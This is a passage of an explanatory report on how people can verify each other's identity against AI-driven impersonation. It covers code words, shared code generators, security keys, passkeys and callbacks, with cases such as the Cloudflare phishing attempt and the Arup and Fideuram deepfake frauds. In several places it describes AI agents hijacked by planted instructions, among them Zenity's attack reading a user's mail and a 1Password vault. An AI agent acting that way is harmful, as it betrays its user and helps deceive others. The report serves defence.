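People often notice an impostor without asking anything, because the impostor doesn't sound like their friend. Dabbour and Somayaji tested this with 22 pairs of people who knew each other. One person in each pair had ten minutes to approve or refuse a series of fictional payments requested by text message, without knowing whether the person asking was their partner or an experimenter. The experimenter could read the pair's earlier messages in the game and copied their phrases. The players decided correctly 72.9% of the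 time, but the researchers do not expect that figure to hold in other settings.

The players relied mostly on shared knowledge, but some also used writing style. One pair, who had been friends for at least six years, made no mistakes, even though the experimenter copied their slang. With another pair, the experimenter succeeded in four of eight attempts, sometimes by pasting the sentence the real partner had just sent.

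Dabbour and Somayaji argue that close friends have detailed expectations of each other, which may be specific to the relationship and hard for anyone else to learn. They write that even a video of a school picnic might not be enough to fake a conversation about it, because the memory is connected to feelings and to what happened before and after. They considered imitating a whole personality the hardest attack. They concluded that believable imitation was not a near-term threat, because chatbots in 2020 could not keep up a full conversation in any style.

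That reason no longer holds. Chatbots now converse fluently, and Barracuda's intruders got usable imitations of two people from short requests. A deepfake researcher forecast in Fortune (2025) that fakes would go from resembling a person to "this behaves like person X over time". The experimenter fooled people after reading a few minutes of messages, while an agent may have ten years of chats that contain both sides of a friendship, including the jokes.

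A friend may still notice a wrong reaction to the picnic. But the players knew an impostor was taking part, and Dabbour and Somayaji suspected that people would do much worse in everyday life, when they aren't looking for one. A strange turn of phrase is still a good reason to become suspicious, but not hearing one is now weak evidence that the person is real.

### Facts that nobody recorded

A question still works if the answer is in neither person's records and an agent can't infer it from them. The best candidates are small things that happened while the two were together, such as what the waiter spilled or who got lost on the way back to the car. The event should be recent enough for both to remember, and neither should have mentioned it in writing since. The asker can search her own messages to check, but she can't search her friend's.

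Recording is making such facts rarer. Meeting software can transcribe a whole video call. Some people also wear small devices that record their conversations, and one such device can capture what everyone in the room says. Carlini and colleagues had a model listen to 680 recorded Enron calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio, and it found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company. The run cost at most $15, so a remark in a recorded meeting is about as easy to find as one in an email. If Vigna had recommended the book on a call with automatic transcription, the title would have been no safer than in a WhatsApp message.

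A question may also work only once. If the friend types his answer into a chat or gives it on a recorded call, the answer is then in the records, and the next check needs a different fact. Two people who see each other every week will have plenty of unrecorded facts to use, but an accountant who meets his client once a year may have one or two.

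## Secret words and codes agreed in person: the FBI's advice to families

Two people who have run short of unrecorded memories can invent a secret instead. In *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) suggests that families agree on a secret word or phrase to prove who they are. The FBI published the notice on 3 December 2024 because criminals were using AI to imitate the voice of a victim's relative in short audio clips, then staging a crisis and asking for money.

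Family code words are older than voice cloning. In Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*, one of the magazine's editors recalls that in elementary school she was to ask for a code word from anyone who claimed her parents had sent them to collect her. Asara Near, an AI developer, was apparently the first to suggest such a word against AI voice clones, proposing a "proof of humanity" word on Twitter on 27 March 2023, according to Kowatek's *Your AI clone could target your family, but there’s a simple defense*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommended a family password in January 2024, in an article that Pam (2024) reposted as *Worried About AI Voice Clone Scams?*. The FBI (2025) repeated the advice in a notice about fake kidnappings. In July 2026 the American Bankers Association recommended a family password to a US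 Senate committee in the *Testimony of Paul Benda* (Benda, 2026).

### Who has a word, and who remembers to ask for it

Most families have not followed the advice. The security company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the US, the UK, Germany, Austria and Switzerland in March 2026. Its report *Face Value* (2026) found that 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness, but only 18% had created a code word. The survey doesn't show whether any of the 18% had ever asked anyone for theirs.

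Most evidence on how people behave under pressure is indirect. One morning in May 2026, a man phoned Deborah Del Mastro in California and said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her daughter. He played what sounded like her daughter crying, cut it off, and ordered Del Mastro not to speak. She followed his instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico while her daughter was at work, according to *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026).

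A code word would have been hard to use on that call because the voice was gone before anyone could question it. Scambusters' *Why you need a family codeword or phrase right now* advises insisting that the supposed kidnapper ask the victim for the word. If he refuses, the mother has learned little, since a real kidnapper might refuse too.

Even on a calmer call, people may not think to ask for a code word. Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor whom Arshad interviewed, finds that people drop their defences when a voice resembles one they know. Jennifer DeStefano, whom scammers targeted with a clone of her 15-year-old's voice, told a Senate subcommittee that people almost certainly never stop a loved one in despair to check who they are. Hany Farid, who studies audio deepfakes at Berkeley, likes code words, but only "assuming the callers have the clarity of mind to remember to ask". In a survey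 by the British bank Starling, 8% said they would send whatever money a caller with a relative's voice needed, even if the call seemed strange. They were predicting their behaviour without the pressure of a real call, so the true figure could well be higher.

Farid and his wife quiz each other on their word from time to time, mainly so they don't forget it. *The Deepfake Fire Drill Every Family Needs*, from the newsletter humanactually, offers an eight-minute exercise with five scenarios, including a text from "mum" and a payment request from a boss. Practice probably helps, though neither source reports a test of it. A fixed rule may help more because, unlike the Ferrari executive, a family that asks for the word at every urgent request for money doesn't have to notice anything odd first.

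### What makes an offline secret strong

Unlike a shared dinner, an invented word has no history. If two people pick the word at random, agree on it face to face and never write it down, an agent has no record to read or alter, no device to operate and nothing to infer the word from, so an impostor can only guess.

An impostor's chance of guessing the secret word depends on how the family chose it. Some word lists contain 7,776 words, one for each possible roll of five dice. A word picked by rolling the dice has 12.9 bits of entropy, so an impostor who has the same list and gets three guesses per call succeeds about once in 2,600 calls.

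Now suppose the family picks the name of a pet or a place, and an agent that has searched their records finds 200 candidates, a number chosen only for illustration. If all the names are equally likely, three guesses succeed 1.5% of the time. A gang that tried this on 10,000 families would guess the word for about 150 of them, compared with about four if every family had chosen its word by rolling dice.

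| Secret | Possibilities | Bits of entropy | Chance of success with three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name from the family's records (illustration) | 200 | 7.6 | 1 in 67 |
| One random word | 7,776 | 12.9 | 1 in 2,592 |
| Six random digits | 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 1 in 333,333 |
| Two random words | about 60 million | 25.8 | 1 in 20 million |

There is no good reason to allow three guesses, because hanging up after one wrong answer cuts an impostor's chance of guessing correctly to a third in each case.

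Most published advice on choosing a word is meant to stop attackers who have only public information. WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, rules out pets and sports teams because a scammer could find them on social media. Benda suggests adding a personal question whose answer isn't on social media or in public records. Neither precaution excludes words or answers that appear in the family's own messages. One Scientific American editor and his wife use a pet name one of them has for the other, and another editor's family took its word from a funny story about her father's childhood. Outsiders would struggle to guess either, but a pet name may appear hundreds of times in a couple's chats, and an agent with access to the family's messages could list their favourite stories and try the obvious words from each.

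### How the word gets out

The most common mistake is probably typing the secret into a message. A third Scientific American editor suggested a question and answer that only her family would know, but a relative immediately put the answer in the group text, so they had to start again. Codefinity, an online coding school, tells families to pick a word in their group chat, which puts it in every member's chat history and backups. Deleting the message doesn't remove it from a copy that someone has already stolen.

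Advice that is more careful can have the same weakness. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* recommends sharing the word in person or over an encrypted channel, and allows people to keep it in a password manager. Encryption protects a message between phones, but an agent that can see the screen can read it after decryption. Some agents can also access password managers, as Zenity's attack on a 1Password vault showed. Anyone who needs a reminder is better off keeping it on a slip of paper at home.

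Microphones are harder to avoid, because a recording pendant or a meeting transcript can capture the word as the family agrees it. A cautious family could leave its devices in another room, or write the word down, show it to everyone and destroy the paper. Like the answer to a personal question, a word spoken on a recorded call is no longer secret, so families should replace the word after using it, or agree a short list in advance and cross off each word once it is used. They should also rehearse in person, because practice calls can be recorded too.

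A fraudster can also get the word by asking for it. He phones the daughter in her mother's voice, says he wants to be sure it's really her, and then uses her answer to fool the mother. An agent with permission to send messages could ask more convincingly by writing from the daughter's own account. Other fraudsters may pose as a bank setting up a safety scheme, which is presumably why Starling Bank promises in *Safe Phrases* that it will never ask customers for their phrase.

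Two rules make it harder to coax a secret word out of someone. Nobody gives the word in writing, and nobody gives it to a person who hasn't proved their identity. The second rule requires two words, one for the asker and one for the reply. For example, a mother says "lantern" and her daughter replies "gravel". A fraudster who phones the daughter without knowing "lantern" won't hear "gravel". But he could phone the mother, hear "lantern", hang up and use it to get "gravel" from the daughter. So the family has to discard both words after any call in which someone fails to give the reply.

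The National Cybersecurity Alliance advises against using the same word in several groups, and the same reasoning supports a separate word for each pair of people. If five relatives share one word, a fraudster who coaxes it from any of them, or finds it in any of their records, can impersonate all five. With a separate word for each pair, a leaked word endangers only one relationship, but the family needs ten words and each person has to remember four.

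People will forget some of these secret words. Scambusters suggests a backup code and, if someone has lost that too, a question that only the real person could answer. A caller who claims to have forgotten both then only has to answer the question, which an AI agent with access to the person's records may be able to do. Families who want the full protection of the word have to refuse money to a relative who can't remember it, at least until they have reached that relative some other way.

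### A word for being forced

A secret word doesn't help if someone forces the real person to say it. When a Scientific American editor tried to agree on a word with her partner, he answered each suggestion with a situation in which hostage-takers could use it without knowing what it meant, and they were still looking for a foolproof one.

A second word, for use under duress, partly solves this. It should sound like a normal answer, so that the attacker believes the check has succeeded. The listener then plays along, sends nothing and calls the police. A commenter on *FBI Warns of Fake Video Scams* (Schneier, 2025) described a military precedent, the "fail safe words" that some forces use so that interrogators can't fool a prisoner with a staged rescue. A duress word needs more secrecy than the ordinary one, because an attacker who finds both labelled in a notes file will know which to demand.

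A family could therefore leave a false word in the notes file, and anyone who later offered that word would reveal that he had been reading their files. The humanactually drill similarly has the listener mention a meal or an aunt that never existed, which puzzles a real relative, while a scammer plays along. An impostor with an agent might search the records for the aunt first, but failing to find her wouldn't prove that she didn't exist.

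### A code generator for two people

Some of these problems come from using a fixed word. In February 2025 the security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to a web tool that replaces it with a changing code. Schneier (2025), in *Pairwise Authentication of Humans*, called it "simple, and clever", and quoted its developer's instructions:

1. Two people, Alice and Bob, sit at the same computer, open the page and enter their names.
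2. The page displays two QR codes, which each scan into an authenticator app on their own phone.
3. Later, on a call, Alice asks Bob for the six-digit code in his app and compares it with the one on her phone.

One reader worked out that both QR codes contain the same secret seed under different labels, so the two phones always show the same code. An overheard code soon expires, and neither person has to remember anything.

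The seed is as exposed as any other file. It appears on a screen during setup, where an agent that works from screenshots could see it. Another reader said he kept all his authenticator codes in two apps and an image of the QR code in a password manager. If Bob's app syncs to a cloud account that his agent can open, the agent has the seed too. Alice's app uses the same seed, so the agent can pose as either of them to the other. Neither would notice, and Alice could not prevent this by being careful with her own phone.

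Keeping the seed on an old phone that never goes online would prevent most of this, provided that the computer used for setup is also free of agents. It doesn't help if the phone is stolen. As one commenter pointed out, the code shows Alice only that she is talking to whoever has Bob's phone. Another imagined Bob calling from an unknown number because a thief has taken all his belongings, including his phone. In the most common emergency story, the caller has an excuse for not having a code, but that excuse wouldn't explain why he can't give a word he had memorized.

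Ben Guarino, a former editor at Scientific American, shares a seed with his brother, and they split the code it generates so that each can check the other. One asks, "Hey, buddy, what's your number?" The other gives the first three digits, and the asker replies with the last three. Each half has only 1,000 possibilities, so an impostor who guesses at random passes once in 1,000 calls on average, more often than if he had to guess one random word. The brother who answers also gives his digits before he knows who is asking, although a code that expires quickly limits the damage.

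Software can check a fixed word without anybody saying it aloud. *Authentication and Key Management Automation in Decentralized Secure Email and Messaging* (Vazquez Sandoval, Atashpendar and Lenzini, 2020) proposed doing this for encrypted mail and chat with password-authenticated key exchange. Both people type the word, and their devices run a calculation that succeeds only if the two entries match. An eavesdropper learns nothing he can use to test guesses later, and an impostor gets one guess per attempt, so even a single memorable word gives substantial protection. But because both people have to type the word, an agent that can see either device could read it.

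A more recent proposal, the IETF's *P2P Presence Verification* (2026), would have devices check for a person as well as a secret. This draft internet standard from April describes how one person could confirm that the other is continuing a relationship they established in person and has recently approved something on the device tied to that relationship. An agent that had only copied a file would fail the second check. The draft was a work in progress, due to expire in October 2026.

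### Codes on paper

Banks and websites have long issued cards or lists of one-time codes, which NIST calls look-up secrets. NIST requires the service to generate the codes at random, make each at least six digits long, deliver them securely, for instance in person or by post, and accept each only once. If the codes are short, the service must also limit consecutive wrong guesses, normally to 100. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code give an attacker a one in 10,000 chance of success, and a suspicious relative would allow far fewer guesses.

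Two people can make their own version with a pair of identical cards listing numbered codes. Alice asks for line seven, Bob reads out the code, and both cross it off. Bob doesn't have to memorise anything, and a recording of the call reveals only a code that has already been used. The card also works if he loses his phone, as long as he still has the wallet he keeps the card in. They can generate the codes with dice and write the cards by hand to avoid leaving a copy on a computer or in a printer's memory.

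The card's weak point is that its owner may photograph it so as not to lose it. Many phones copy photos to the cloud, where an agent can read the whole card at once. A thief who takes the card also gets every unused code, but the owner is more likely to notice a missing card than a copied seed.

| Test | Random word, memorised | Shared code generator | Handwritten card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the secret? | Only if someone has typed or recorded it | Yes, if it can see the app | Only if someone has photographed it |
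| Can it work it out from other records? | No | Yes, from any copy of the seed | No |
| Can it operate the device or channel? | There is no device | Yes, if it controls either phone | There is no device |
| Can it alter the record the verifier relies on? | No | Yes, if it can replace the seed on the asker's phone | No |

### Relaying the secret between two victims

An attacker can beat all three without learning the secret in advance. He phones the mother in the daughter's voice and, at the same moment, the daughter in the mother's voice. When the mother asks for line seven of the card, he asks the daughter for it and repeats her answer. A mutual challenge doesn't stop him, because he can relay the mother's answers too. This once took two good mimics and a lot of nerve, but AI can now supply both voices and carry on both conversations. One of Schneier's commenters imagined a subtler version,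 in which an AI sits in the middle of a genuine call between two executives and inserts a passage about a payment.

The relay works because a spoken code, like a typed one, works for whoever repeats it first. NIST does not treat typed codes as phishing-resistant because of this weakness.

Families can make the relay harder by using different secret words for different purposes. For example, the daughter could have one word for everyday checks and another that she gives only when she is asking for money. An attacker who poses as her to ask her mother for money then has to get the money word from the daughter, who hasn't asked for money, and his request may alert her. This depends on her remembering the rule while someone who sounds like her mother presses her to break it. Hanging up and dialling the other person's usual number is simpler, and it removes the attacker from the middle unless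 he has also tampered with the number or taken over the phone.

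## Hardware security keys and passkeys: the 2022 phishing of Cloudflare

In July 2022, attackers tried this kind of relay, using login codes, on employees of Cloudflare, a US company that provides security and content delivery services for websites. They obtained three correct passwords but couldn't log in.

According to Cloudflare (2022), at least 76 employees received text messages on their work and personal phones within a minute, and some of their relatives got them too. The messages linked to a copy of the login page that another company, Okta, provides for Cloudflare's staff. The copy's web address combined the two companies' names, and the attackers had registered it less than 40 minutes earlier. The copy sent the attackers whatever a victim typed, then asked for the code from the victim's authenticator app, so that the attackers could enter both on the real page before the code expired.

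Three employees entered their usernames and passwords on the phishing page. The attackers tried the passwords on the real page but couldn't complete the login, because Cloudflare requires a security key for all its applications. A security key is a small physical device that signs login requests with a secret it never releases. Cloudflare doesn't use app codes, so its staff had none to give away.

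Cloudflare thinks the attack would have breached most organisations. A very similar attack breached the communications company Twilio at about the same time. Cloudflare doesn't say how Twilio's staff logged in, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The login step by step

When someone registers a security key with a website, the device generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. The site can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but can't use it to make one. A passkey is the same kind of credential, but it may be stored on a phone or laptop, or copied between devices.

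Grafnetter (2026), in *Pass-the-Passkey Family of Attacks*, sets out what happens at each later login:

1. The site sends the browser a challenge, a random value that it will use only once.
2. The browser adds the address of the page that asked for the login. It fills in the true address itself, so the page can't supply a false one.
3. The browser condenses this into a short hash and passes it to the device. The device adds some data of its own, such as whether someone touched it, and signs the result with the private key.
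4. The site checks the signature with the public key. It should also check that the challenge is the one it issued and that the address is its own.

Cloudflare's attackers could have fetched a genuine challenge from the real login page and passed it to an employee through the fake one. But her browser would have included the fake page's address in the signed data, and the real site would have rejected the signature. The key is also registered for the real site's address, so the device would have had no key to use on the fake page. Unlike the Ferrari executive, she wouldn't have needed to notice anything odd. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires that the protection not depend on the user's vigilance.

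The address check depends on the browser correctly identifying the site it is connected to. Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026), in *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, defeated it by changing the browser's list of trusted certificate issuers, installing a certificate for the site they were imitating and intercepting the traffic. They also built a corrupted device that generated keys they already knew. Both attacks took substantial effort, and they concluded that the claim of phishing resistance "largely holds true". An agent that can change system settings might make some of this easier, but a stranger with only a fake website cannot change those settings.

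### What the records contain

An agent that has read all of a woman's mail, files and chats may find the receipt for her security key and a list of the sites where she uses it, but those records don't contain the private key. An outsider who steals a site's database gets only public keys. An old signature is no use either, because it answers a challenge that the site won't issue again. NIST requires challenges of at least 64 bits, so a random one is very unlikely to recur.

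This protection works only if the site carries out the standard's 25-step checking procedure. In January 2026 Grafnetter found that Windows 11 was saving complete signed logins in a log that any ordinary user could read. Microsoft's cloud login service, Entra ID, didn't check whether it had already accepted a signature. So a person or AI agent that read the log soon enough could log in as whoever had just used the computer, even an administrator with a security key. Since an update on 14 July 2026, Windows has kept only a fragment of each signature in the log.

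### What a touch or a PIN proves

Security keys usually wait for a touch before they sign. NIST calls this authentication intent, which is meant to make it harder for malware to use a key without the owner's knowledge. An agent on the same laptop can start a login but can't touch the key. The touch shows that someone is present, but that person could be a colleague or a thief.

A PIN or fingerprint is evidence that the person using the device is its owner. The device or the computer it is attached to checks the PIN, so the site never receives it. NIST requires at least four characters and allows no more than ten wrong tries in a row, which gives a thief at most one chance in 1,000 of guessing a random four-digit PIN. An agent may have a better chance if the owner used her year of birth or saved the PIN in a notes file, but whoever uses the PIN also needs the device. NIST does not always accept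 a face scan as evidence that the owner intends to log in, because a phone's camera may capture her face while she is doing something else. In such cases, NIST also requires a tap.

The signed data includes a bit that records whether the device verified its user, but some sites don't check it. *Pass the Passkey*, a report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that eBay and some other sites requested verification but accepted logins without it. Until eBay fixed this, anyone with a user's registered device could log in to that user's account without being verified.

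Neither a touch nor a PIN shows what the person is agreeing to. The signature covers the challenge, the site's address and the type of request, but in an ordinary login it doesn't cover any payment that may follow. If a woman asks her agent to book a train and a planted instruction makes it open her bank's login page as well, she may assume that the request for a touch is part of the booking. Grafnetter showed that malware can also keep showing a user trustworthy-looking Windows login prompts until she approves one. Preventing this would take a signature tied to one transaction.

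### Browsers that are already logged in

A cookie keeps the session open after a login, so an agent working in that browser doesn't need the security key. A key on the victim's account would not have stopped Zenity's script, which read her Gmail through an open session.

The phishing page aimed at Cloudflare ended by trying to install AnyDesk, a remote-control program that would have let the attackers work on the employee's own machine. None of the three employees got that far, and Cloudflare says its security software would have blocked the installation.

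Attackers can also steal the session itself. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, by the Google engineers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), explains that malware copies cookies from the browser's files or memory and sends them to its operator, who may sell them. Cookies often last a long time, so the buyer can use the account without a password or key. The paper says that software alone can't reliably prevent this theft on any operating system.

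Google's remedy ties the session to the computer. Chrome has the computer's security chip generate a key pair for each session, and the private key can't leave the chip. The site issues short-lived cookies and gives Chrome a new one only if Chrome proves that it can still use the key, so a stolen cookie soon stops working.

Chrome 146 brought Device Bound Session Credentials to Windows users in April 2026, with macOS to follow. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the feature was on by default for customers of Google Workspace, the company's office suite. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" but give no figure. The protection works only if the site supports it and the computer has a suitable chip.

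Tying the session to a device stops an outsider who has copied the cookies, but it doesn't affect an agent in the owner's browser, because Chrome keeps renewing the session while the agent works. A site can limit such an agent by asking for the key again before sensitive steps, such as a change of bank details. The owner then has to touch the key, which gives them a chance to question the request.

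### Passkeys that can be copied

People lose phones, so Apple, Google and several password managers copy passkeys between a user's devices through the cloud. These are called synced passkeys, while a passkey that stays on one device is called device-bound. *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials*, a 2025 comparison of the two, points out that a synced passkey can't stay locked inside one device's secure hardware, so malware may be able to steal it from memory.

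The syncing account is another weak point. *SoK* (2024), a review of how people log in to websites, concludes that a synced passkey is in practice only as secure as the cloud account behind it. Apple and Google require both a login to that account and the code that unlocks one of the owner's devices. But *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* found that some providers ask only for a master password, which opens both the account and the store of passkeys. If the owner has saved that password where an agent can read it, the agent can get all her passkeys.

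Criminals already target password manager accounts. Datadog's *Hook, line, and vault* (2026) traces a phishing kit aimed at 1Password users. In September 2025 the kit collected only basic login details, but by February 2026 it also prompted them for two-factor codes.

Google has tried to make synced passkeys safer by having an isolated part of its cloud do the signing for Chrome on desktop computers. In August 2026 Unit 42 showed that malware on a Windows computer could bypass this protection. One attack used the computer's security chip to approve a login without any action by the user. Another obtained the master key that protects all the passkeys synced to the account, including future ones. Unit 42 said Google had no way to replace that key.

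All of these attacks needed malware on the victim's computer, but none needed administrator rights. An agent that can run programs under its owner's login has much the same access. A planted instruction might therefore make it do what the malware did, although Unit 42 didn't test any agents.

NIST does not allow synced passkeys, which it calls "inherently exportable", at its highest level of assurance. At that level, the private key has to stay inside hardware that ordinary software can't read, either a separate security key or a chip built into the computer.

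Non-exportable keys can still be misused. In Unit 42's first attack, the chip never revealed its key, but it signed what the malware gave it. A key that needs a touch before signing is harder to misuse, and NIST requires a deliberate act of this kind when a cryptographic key serves as a single factor at the highest level. A device-bound key is lost with its device, so someone has to decide whether to issue a replacement.

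| Test | Security key that needs a touch | Synced passkey |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent read the secret? | No, it never leaves the device | Not normally, but malware on the computer may extract it |
| Can it work it out from other records? | No | No |
| Can it operate the device or channel? | No, but it can ask the owner for a touch | Sometimes, if the site doesn't check for a PIN or fingerprint |
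| Can it alter the record the verifier relies on? | Yes, if it can add another key to the account | Yes, if it can add another key to the account |

### Weaker ways into the same account

An account with a key is only as safe as the weakest login method the site still accepts. Abnormal AI's *iAuthFlow v2 Enrolls Google Passkeys That Survive Password Resets* (2026) describes a phishing kit sold on a Russian-language crime forum for $10,000 or more. In the seller's video, the victim's Gmail account has a passkey, but Google also accepts a code from an authenticator app. The victim types the code into a fake page, and the kit passes it on to Google. Within six seconds of the login, the kit adds its own passkey to the account. The victim later changes the password, which ends the attacker's session, but the attacker logs back in with the new passkey.

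Abnormal AI worked from the seller's posts and videos and did not run the attack, though it says the result is consistent with how passkeys work. The method was close to the one that failed at Cloudflare, but Cloudflare required a key, while Google offered the passkey only as one option. Google lets Workspace administrators require a key or passkey.

Most people's accounts probably still allow other ways to log in, such as passwords. *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), by the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that promotes passkeys, counts 5 billion of them in active use. It reports that 75% of consumers have turned them on for at least some accounts, and that 68% of organisations are deploying, piloting or rolling them out for employees. But people still widely use passwords alongside them.

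Emailed codes and saved backup codes can also serve as fallbacks, so an agent that finds the backup codes in a cloud drive may not need the key.

An agent might also add a passkey without an outsider's help. Services may ask for further proof first, but that proof can be weak. LinkedIn, for example, emails the user a challenge, which an agent that reads her mail could answer. *Maybe there's only one passkey?*, by Daffalla, Myers and colleagues, reports that LinkedIn does not then email her about the new passkey.

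Daffalla and colleagues also tested whether people could remove an intruder's passkey. They asked 31 participants to investigate a simulated break-in to a Google, LinkedIn or PayPal account and secure it, which meant removing the passkey, changing the password and ending the intruder's sessions. No participant managed all three unaided. Some assumed a new password was enough, and many trusted Google's Security Checkup, which doesn't cover passkeys. The participants all had university degrees, and seven were consultants who help abuse victims secure their accounts, so the general public would probably do no better.

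### Evidence from attacks on keys and passkeys

Recent criminal campaigns mostly exploit unfamiliarity with passkeys. *Passkey-themed social engineering leads to identity and cloud compromise* (Ramakrishnan, Vaghela and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who used passkeys as a pretext to take over work accounts. They added their own login methods, then went through the victims' email and files in Microsoft's cloud.

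Okta's *Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* examines a phishing kit whose pages imitate passkey registration without registering a passkey. A real registration normally opens a dialog from the operating system, and the kit relies on victims not knowing this. In both cases the attackers used the passkey as a pretext and didn't need to defeat the cryptography.

Research on the browser is more worrying for people who use agents. SiliconANGLE's *New research shows passkeys can be hijacked through malicious extensions* (August 2025) described work by the security company SquareX as revealing a critical flaw in passkeys. Grafnetter says more precisely that the address check depends on a trustworthy browser, and that a malicious extension can undermine it. A hijacked browser agent, like the one in Zenity's attack, might interfere with a passkey login in a similar way.

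The most favourable evidence comes from companies that made keys compulsory. Cloudflare said in 2022 that it had suffered no account takeovers since keys replaced apps that generate login codes, and that neither it nor Google had seen a successful phishing attack since moving to keys. But Cloudflare sells the access controls that it credits alongside the keys, and a company can count only the takeovers it notices. Cloudflare's login records from July 2022 are stronger evidence, because they show that the key requirement blocked attackers who had the correct passwords.

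## Calling back on a known number: Arup and later payment frauds

A security key protects a login, but it can't verify that a payment instruction comes from the boss. The usual advice is to end the contact and call the person back on a number obtained independently. Published accounts of three large payment frauds since 2024 mention no such call before the money was sent.

The best known of these frauds hit Arup, the British engineering and design firm, early in 2024. An employee in its Hong Kong office joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. He sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, in 15 transfers. According to the Hong Kong news site HKFP, police said that everyone else on the call was an impersonation. The fraudsters had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube. They recorded the fake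 footage in advance, so it couldn't respond to anything he said.

Prakash (2024) reports in *A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* that the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. He realised what had happened when he checked with head office in the UK. The company began its own inquiries about a week after the fraudsters' first contact. All 15 transfers had gone through before police received a report on 29 January.

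He could have made the same check on the first day. Arup said nobody had compromised its internal systems, so a call to head office would probably have reached the real people at any point that week. But the video call may have made a further check seem unnecessary, because several colleagues appeared to take part, all of them faked by the same fraudsters.

### Fideuram and the lawyer's voice

In February 2026 Fideuram, an Italian bank in the Intesa Sanpaolo group, sent about €95 million to accounts abroad. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells an investigation by the newspaper *Corriere della Sera*. The bank's president received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and hinted at technical problems that kept Intesa from paying directly. Then the president took a phone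 call from a man who sounded exactly like the head of a big law firm's Italian office, whom he knew personally. Emails that appeared to come from the firm supplied the account details, and the president had the finance director send the money.

All of these contacts were incoming. No account mentions the president calling either man back on a number the bank already had. The real lawyer knew nothing about the deal, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), so a call to his office would very likely have stopped the payment.

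Fideuram's internal controls raised the alarm only after the money had gone. A bank in China then returned more than €40 million, and a judge seized another €13 million that prosecutors had found in Portugal. At least €36 million, which the fraudsters converted into cryptocurrency, is still missing. Sky TG24's *Truffa a Fideuram, falso messaggio WhatsApp e Ia* (2026) gives the same figure.

Much of this reporting goes back to one newspaper, but the bank's accounts are consistent with it. Zazoom's *Truffato l’ex presidente di Fideuram Spillati 95 milioni con IA e Whatsapp* (2026), an excerpt from the newspaper *La Verità*, reports that the bank set aside €38 million in the first half of 2026 for charges outside its ordinary business, compared with zero a year earlier.

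### The $129 million indictment

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment accusing three men of impersonating chief executives and lawyers to steal from companies around the world. Police in Spain and the United Kingdom arrested the men between June and September, and extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). The department uses "super intelligence" to mean what the indictment calls artificial intelligence.

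Prosecutors put the losses at more than $129 million. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) totals the six losses that the department itemises at about $31.9 million, a quarter of that figure. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), and closely resembled the one at Fideuram. An employee, often in accounting, received an email in the chief executive's name about a confidential deal. The gang then used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice, and sometimes his image, on a phone or video call. The fake chief executive told the employee to contact a lawyer at a major firm. The gang also impersonated the lawyer, who eventually told the employee where to wire the money.

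One of the accused kept a handwritten script for these calls, titled "Lawyer Call". ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) quotes prosecutors saying it helped him sound like a real attorney. Citing the department's announcement, Bot Mutiny reports that the script also contained language meant to discourage employees from talking to colleagues.

Brinsa's *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* quotes the lawyer's lines from the indictment. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed a non-disclosure agreement, the lawyer would reply that the chief executive had expected the question and that the "answer is not yet". An employee who then spoke to a colleague would seem to be going behind the chief executive's back.

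The gang chose the lawyer and presumably supplied the contact details. Contacting the lawyer could also feel like a callback, because the employee made the contact himself. The gang generally borrowed real identities, so a search for the name would probably have turned up a real lawyer at a real firm. If the employee had phoned that firm's switchboard, he would probably have reached a lawyer who had never heard of the deal.

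### How to make a callback

Businesses used callbacks long before voice cloning, mainly against fraudsters who pose as a supplier by email and ask for a change of bank details. The FBI put losses from this kind of fraud at nearly $2.7 billion in 2022. A guide for business customers from J.P. Morgan, published in 2023, contains most of the procedure:

1. End the call, or leave the email unanswered.
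2. Find the person's number in a record that already existed before the request.
3. Dial it, and speak to the person who is responsible for the request.
4. Confirm the payment details, and make sure that anyone who later relies on the check knows how it was done.

The guide warns against accepting an incoming call in place of an outgoing one. Fraudsters who have taken over a supplier's mailbox may know that the customer makes callbacks, so they phone first and offer to confirm the details. An AI agent that reads the mailbox could learn this just as easily, for example from an old message in which the customer explained its rules.

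A callback also fails when the customer speaks to the wrong person. In J.P. Morgan's example, a customer calls someone in the supplier's accounts department, who emails the finance chief to ask whether the change is genuine. A fraudster who controls the finance chief's mailbox replies that it is. Everyone has followed the procedure as they understood it, but the confirmation came by email.

The guide also warns companies that when the bank queries a payment, they should not assume an employee made a callback. An employee who says they "called to confirm" may have dialled a number in the fraudster's email.

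### Where the number comes from

A callback is only as reliable as the source of the number. Phone numbers aren't secret, so an agent that reads one or works it out from other records learns little beyond which line to attack. Its ability to operate the line depends on the phone and the phone company, regardless of where the verifier found the number. The sources differ mainly in whether the agent can alter the record that holds the number.

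| Source of the number | Can an agent alter it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
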